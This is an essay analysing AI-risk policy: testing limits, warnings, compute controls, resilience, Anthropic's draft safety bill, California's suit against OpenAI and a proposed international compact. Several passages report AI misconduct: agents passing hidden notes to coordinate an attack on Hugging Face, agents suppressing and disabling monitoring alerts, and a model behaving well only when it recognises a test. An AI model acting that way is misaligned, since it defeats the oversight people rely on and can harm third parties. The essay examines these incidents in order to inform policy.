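Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before they trust it with anything important. This argument is convincing for faults that show up early, but a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass every stage of testing. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can look inside a model for signs of it.

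The evidence is mixed. OpenAI's agents left notes for one another in May 2026 and used a similar method two months later to organise the attack on Hugging Face, so the small failure resembled the large one. But Apollo Research concluded that its tests of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 could not give reliable evidence that the model's aims matched its developer's, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

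More capable AI systems may also be harder to monitor. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI found agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, and that it later published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. The Straits Times reports in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute says there is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems.

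Success with today's models is therefore weak evidence about how well the methods will work on much stronger ones, although none of this shows that they will fail. So Christiano's experiments are most useful if researchers deliberately include models that try to hide what they are doing.

### Do warnings lead to action?

Even a clear warning does not help if nobody acts on it. OpenAI restarted its tests in July after staff had twice noticed the agents' messages. In response to the larger incident that followed, OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and added monitoring, California's attorney general opened an investigation in September, and Britain's prime minister called for an international agreement in November.

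Governments have done less about warnings that don't involve a dramatic event. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan write that people on both sides of the debate support transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but that the US federal government had taken no concrete action on them. They blame decades of accumulated procedures and veto points. The Singapore Consensus notes that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to reduce the danger, but that companies lacked the commercial incentive to do so.

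Outsiders also can't act on warnings they never hear about. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on the allegation yet. If it is true, policymakers trying to learn from these failures could see only about a third of them.

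### How long can prevention hold?

Toner separates two aims that people often confuse. A government might want to control whichever AI systems are the most advanced at the time, or to keep a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, away from everyone who might misuse it. The most advanced systems need enormous computing clusters, which officials can find. But a fixed capability gets cheaper to develop every year and eventually no longer needs such a cluster.

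Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with a few enrichment plants and end up suspecting anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that even with this advantage, nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

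Bernardi and colleagues report that training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least US$4.6 million in computing, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs keep falling, a licensing system designed for a few large companies will eventually have to cover thousands of small ones.

This is a strong argument against relying on permanent limits to keep a particular capability from criminals, but a weaker one against temporary limits. Suppose hospitals and power companies need 12 months to prepare for a new kind of attack, and criminals will get an open model capable of it in four. Delaying that by eight months would give the hospitals and power companies enough time, but if they don't use it to prepare, the delay only postpones the damage.

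Toner says her argument does not cover AI takeover, and that controls on advanced chips are more realistic when the aim is to limit who can build the largest clusters. The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares propose therefore has a better chance of working than a ban on dangerous hacking tools. But the ability to overpower humanity would also be a fixed level of capability, and it would become cheaper to reach as training methods improved. Enforcement of a halt would therefore have to keep getting stricter, or the underlying safety problem would have to be solved before enforcement failed.

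### Does resilience work against the worst cases?

Bengio and colleagues describe current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while software that detects AI-made content is still at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence that most measures work against AI-enabled harms. In biology, one study they cite suggests that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

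The best historical evidence for resilience comes from computer security. In the early years of the internet, teenagers could take down major shopping sites, and worms did billions of dollars of damage. Kapoor and Narayanan write that societies responded with better software, automatic testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than with restrictions on access to computers. Tools that find flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and they came to be used mainly for defense. But defenders could improve over many years because the internet survived each attack. This history is therefore weak evidence about harms that nobody survives or can respond to.

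Toner admits that adaptation may be too slow if AI advances very quickly and several new threats arrive together. Gruetzemacher tries to extend resilience to loss of control by building physical limits that would keep even the worst incident containable. Nobody has tested these measures against a superintelligent system, and nobody could do so safely.

An organisation's resilience also depends on services that other organisations run. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because damaged roads and railways kept staff from getting to work. An airport that had planned only for its own recovery would not have anticipated these delays.

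Resilience is also hard to fund, because everyone benefits from it and no single company has much reason to pay for it. Bengio and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute gave grants of up to £4 million in total for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI reached US$33.9 billion in 2024. Since then, the OpenAI Foundation has pledged US$25 billion to causes that include AI resilience, and the latest British Budget has added £500 million for testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Nobody yet knows how much safer this spending will make society.

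### What prevention costs

Limits on AI capabilities also block good uses. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a model trained to forget virology, which is less useful to terrorists but also to students and to scientists working on vaccines. If DNA suppliers screened their orders well enough, developers might be able to leave more knowledge of virology in the model.

Prevention can also concentrate power. If only a few companies are allowed to build advanced models, they face less competition, and only their own researchers can study the models closely. Narayanan and Kapoor add that thousands of products would then depend on the same few models, so one flaw could expose them all. They compare this to the worms of the 2000s, which spread so widely because most computers ran Microsoft Windows. A society that relied on keeping a model secret would also be badly prepared if someone stole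 it.

Governments have overestimated such dangers before. In the 1990s, US officials feared that encryption software would help criminals, so the government restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The courts and later administrations rolled back most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, people would have lost large benefits.

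Narayanan and Kapoor also object to weighing these costs against estimated probabilities of catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but AI catastrophes have no comparable record, and experts' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They therefore prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions proved wrong, and they want governments to avoid restrictions that reasonable people can reject.

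Their rule works well for choosing between resilience measures, but it doesn't settle what to do about a possible single-shot harm. Any decision to let someone create mirror bacteria is also made without reliable probabilities, and an error could be permanent. Prevention sacrifices little here, because few people want to make the bacteria and the expected benefits are modest. Restricting a model that millions of people use for medicine or programming would sacrifice much more, so it needs stronger evidence. For most misuse, a short delay combined with serious preparation makes better use of the available evidence than a permanent ban or immediate release.

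### A bill that requires imminent danger

On 16 October 2026, the news site Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of the US Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than US$1 billion in damage (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports the same limits). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses similar figures for casualties and damage.

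The process would have several steps:

1. Independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay, assess the company and its models.
2. If they find an imminent risk of a listed kind, they report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. To block the model, the department asks a federal court for an order and makes its own detailed case.
4. The court decides without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and considers how an order would harm the developer, users and the public.

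Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to have licences, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. One lawyer expects self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft would also override some state laws and prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim credits the draft with better rules on security, failures of containment and automated AI research.

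A legal test that requires danger to be "imminent" works badly for irreversible harms. Suppose evaluators think there is a 2 per cent chance that an open model will help someone start a pandemic within five years. Many people would want to stop the release, but a court could reasonably decide that the danger was not imminent. By the time it was, the weights would be on thousands of computers and a court order would achieve little. The test is better suited to a hosted model, which the developer could still switch off at that point.

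There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because a government that can block any product by calling it dangerous could use that power against a company it dislikes. Kapoor and Narayanan already see signs of this in the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. A judge could demand evidence, but not proof that disaster is close. For example, the law could require less certainty when a release can't be reversed.

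Anthropic told Politico that the bill contained "sensible policies". After safety advocates objected, the company said it would revise the wording on state laws, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

### A lawsuit after the failure

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, which the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance, meaning they interfere with rights the whole community shares. OpenAI replied that every major AI company faces the same problem, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

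California is asking for penalties of US$2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. Even a thousand violations each would cost them only US$5 million in total. The other demands could matter far more. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants a court to order changes to the company's practices. Such an order would be a court-enforced form of fix-after-failure, in which a failure that people could contain leads to changes meant to prevent a worse one.

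The threat of a lawsuit deters a company less when the possible damage is more than the company could pay. Suppose a company worth US$100 billion takes a 1 per cent risk of causing US$1 trillion of damage. The average damage is US$10 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its own average loss is US$1 billion. It would profit from taking the risk if it expected to earn more than US$1 billion by doing so. Victims also can't sue a criminal whom nobody can identify, and after a true single-shot harm there might be no court to hear the case.

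### A proposed international agreement

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI on 30 November 2026. Britain will try to get the G20 countries to agree to it during its presidency of the group in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
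- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

These address several of the failures in July, when OpenAI's staff did not understand what the agents were doing and Hugging Face did not know who was attacking it. But the compact is so far only a list of aims. The AI Security Institute has not yet published the standards for discussion, and nobody has said what would happen to a country or company that broke them. Keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors would be especially hard because open models soon match closed ones.

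Britain is giving an international agreement priority over an AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It is also preparing for attacks through a separate Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would set stricter security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

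| Measure | When it would act | What it could reach | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Before a release, or while a model is in use | Biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, if a court finds the danger imminent | Fraud, false content, gradual harms and published weights |
| California's lawsuit | After an incident | Unsafe practices at a known company | Unknown criminals, and losses too large to pay for |
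| Manchester Compact | Mainly before the harm | Risky development in countries that take part | Developers elsewhere, and published weights |
| Britain's cyber bill | Before and during an attack | Intrusions and outages in essential services | Pandemics, and data that intruders have already copied |

The compact is the only one of these measures meant to apply across borders, which matters most for pandemics, published weights and loss of control. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the compact needs the support of the US and China. Most of the leading developers are in these two countries, so an agreement without them would leave out the systems it is mainly about.
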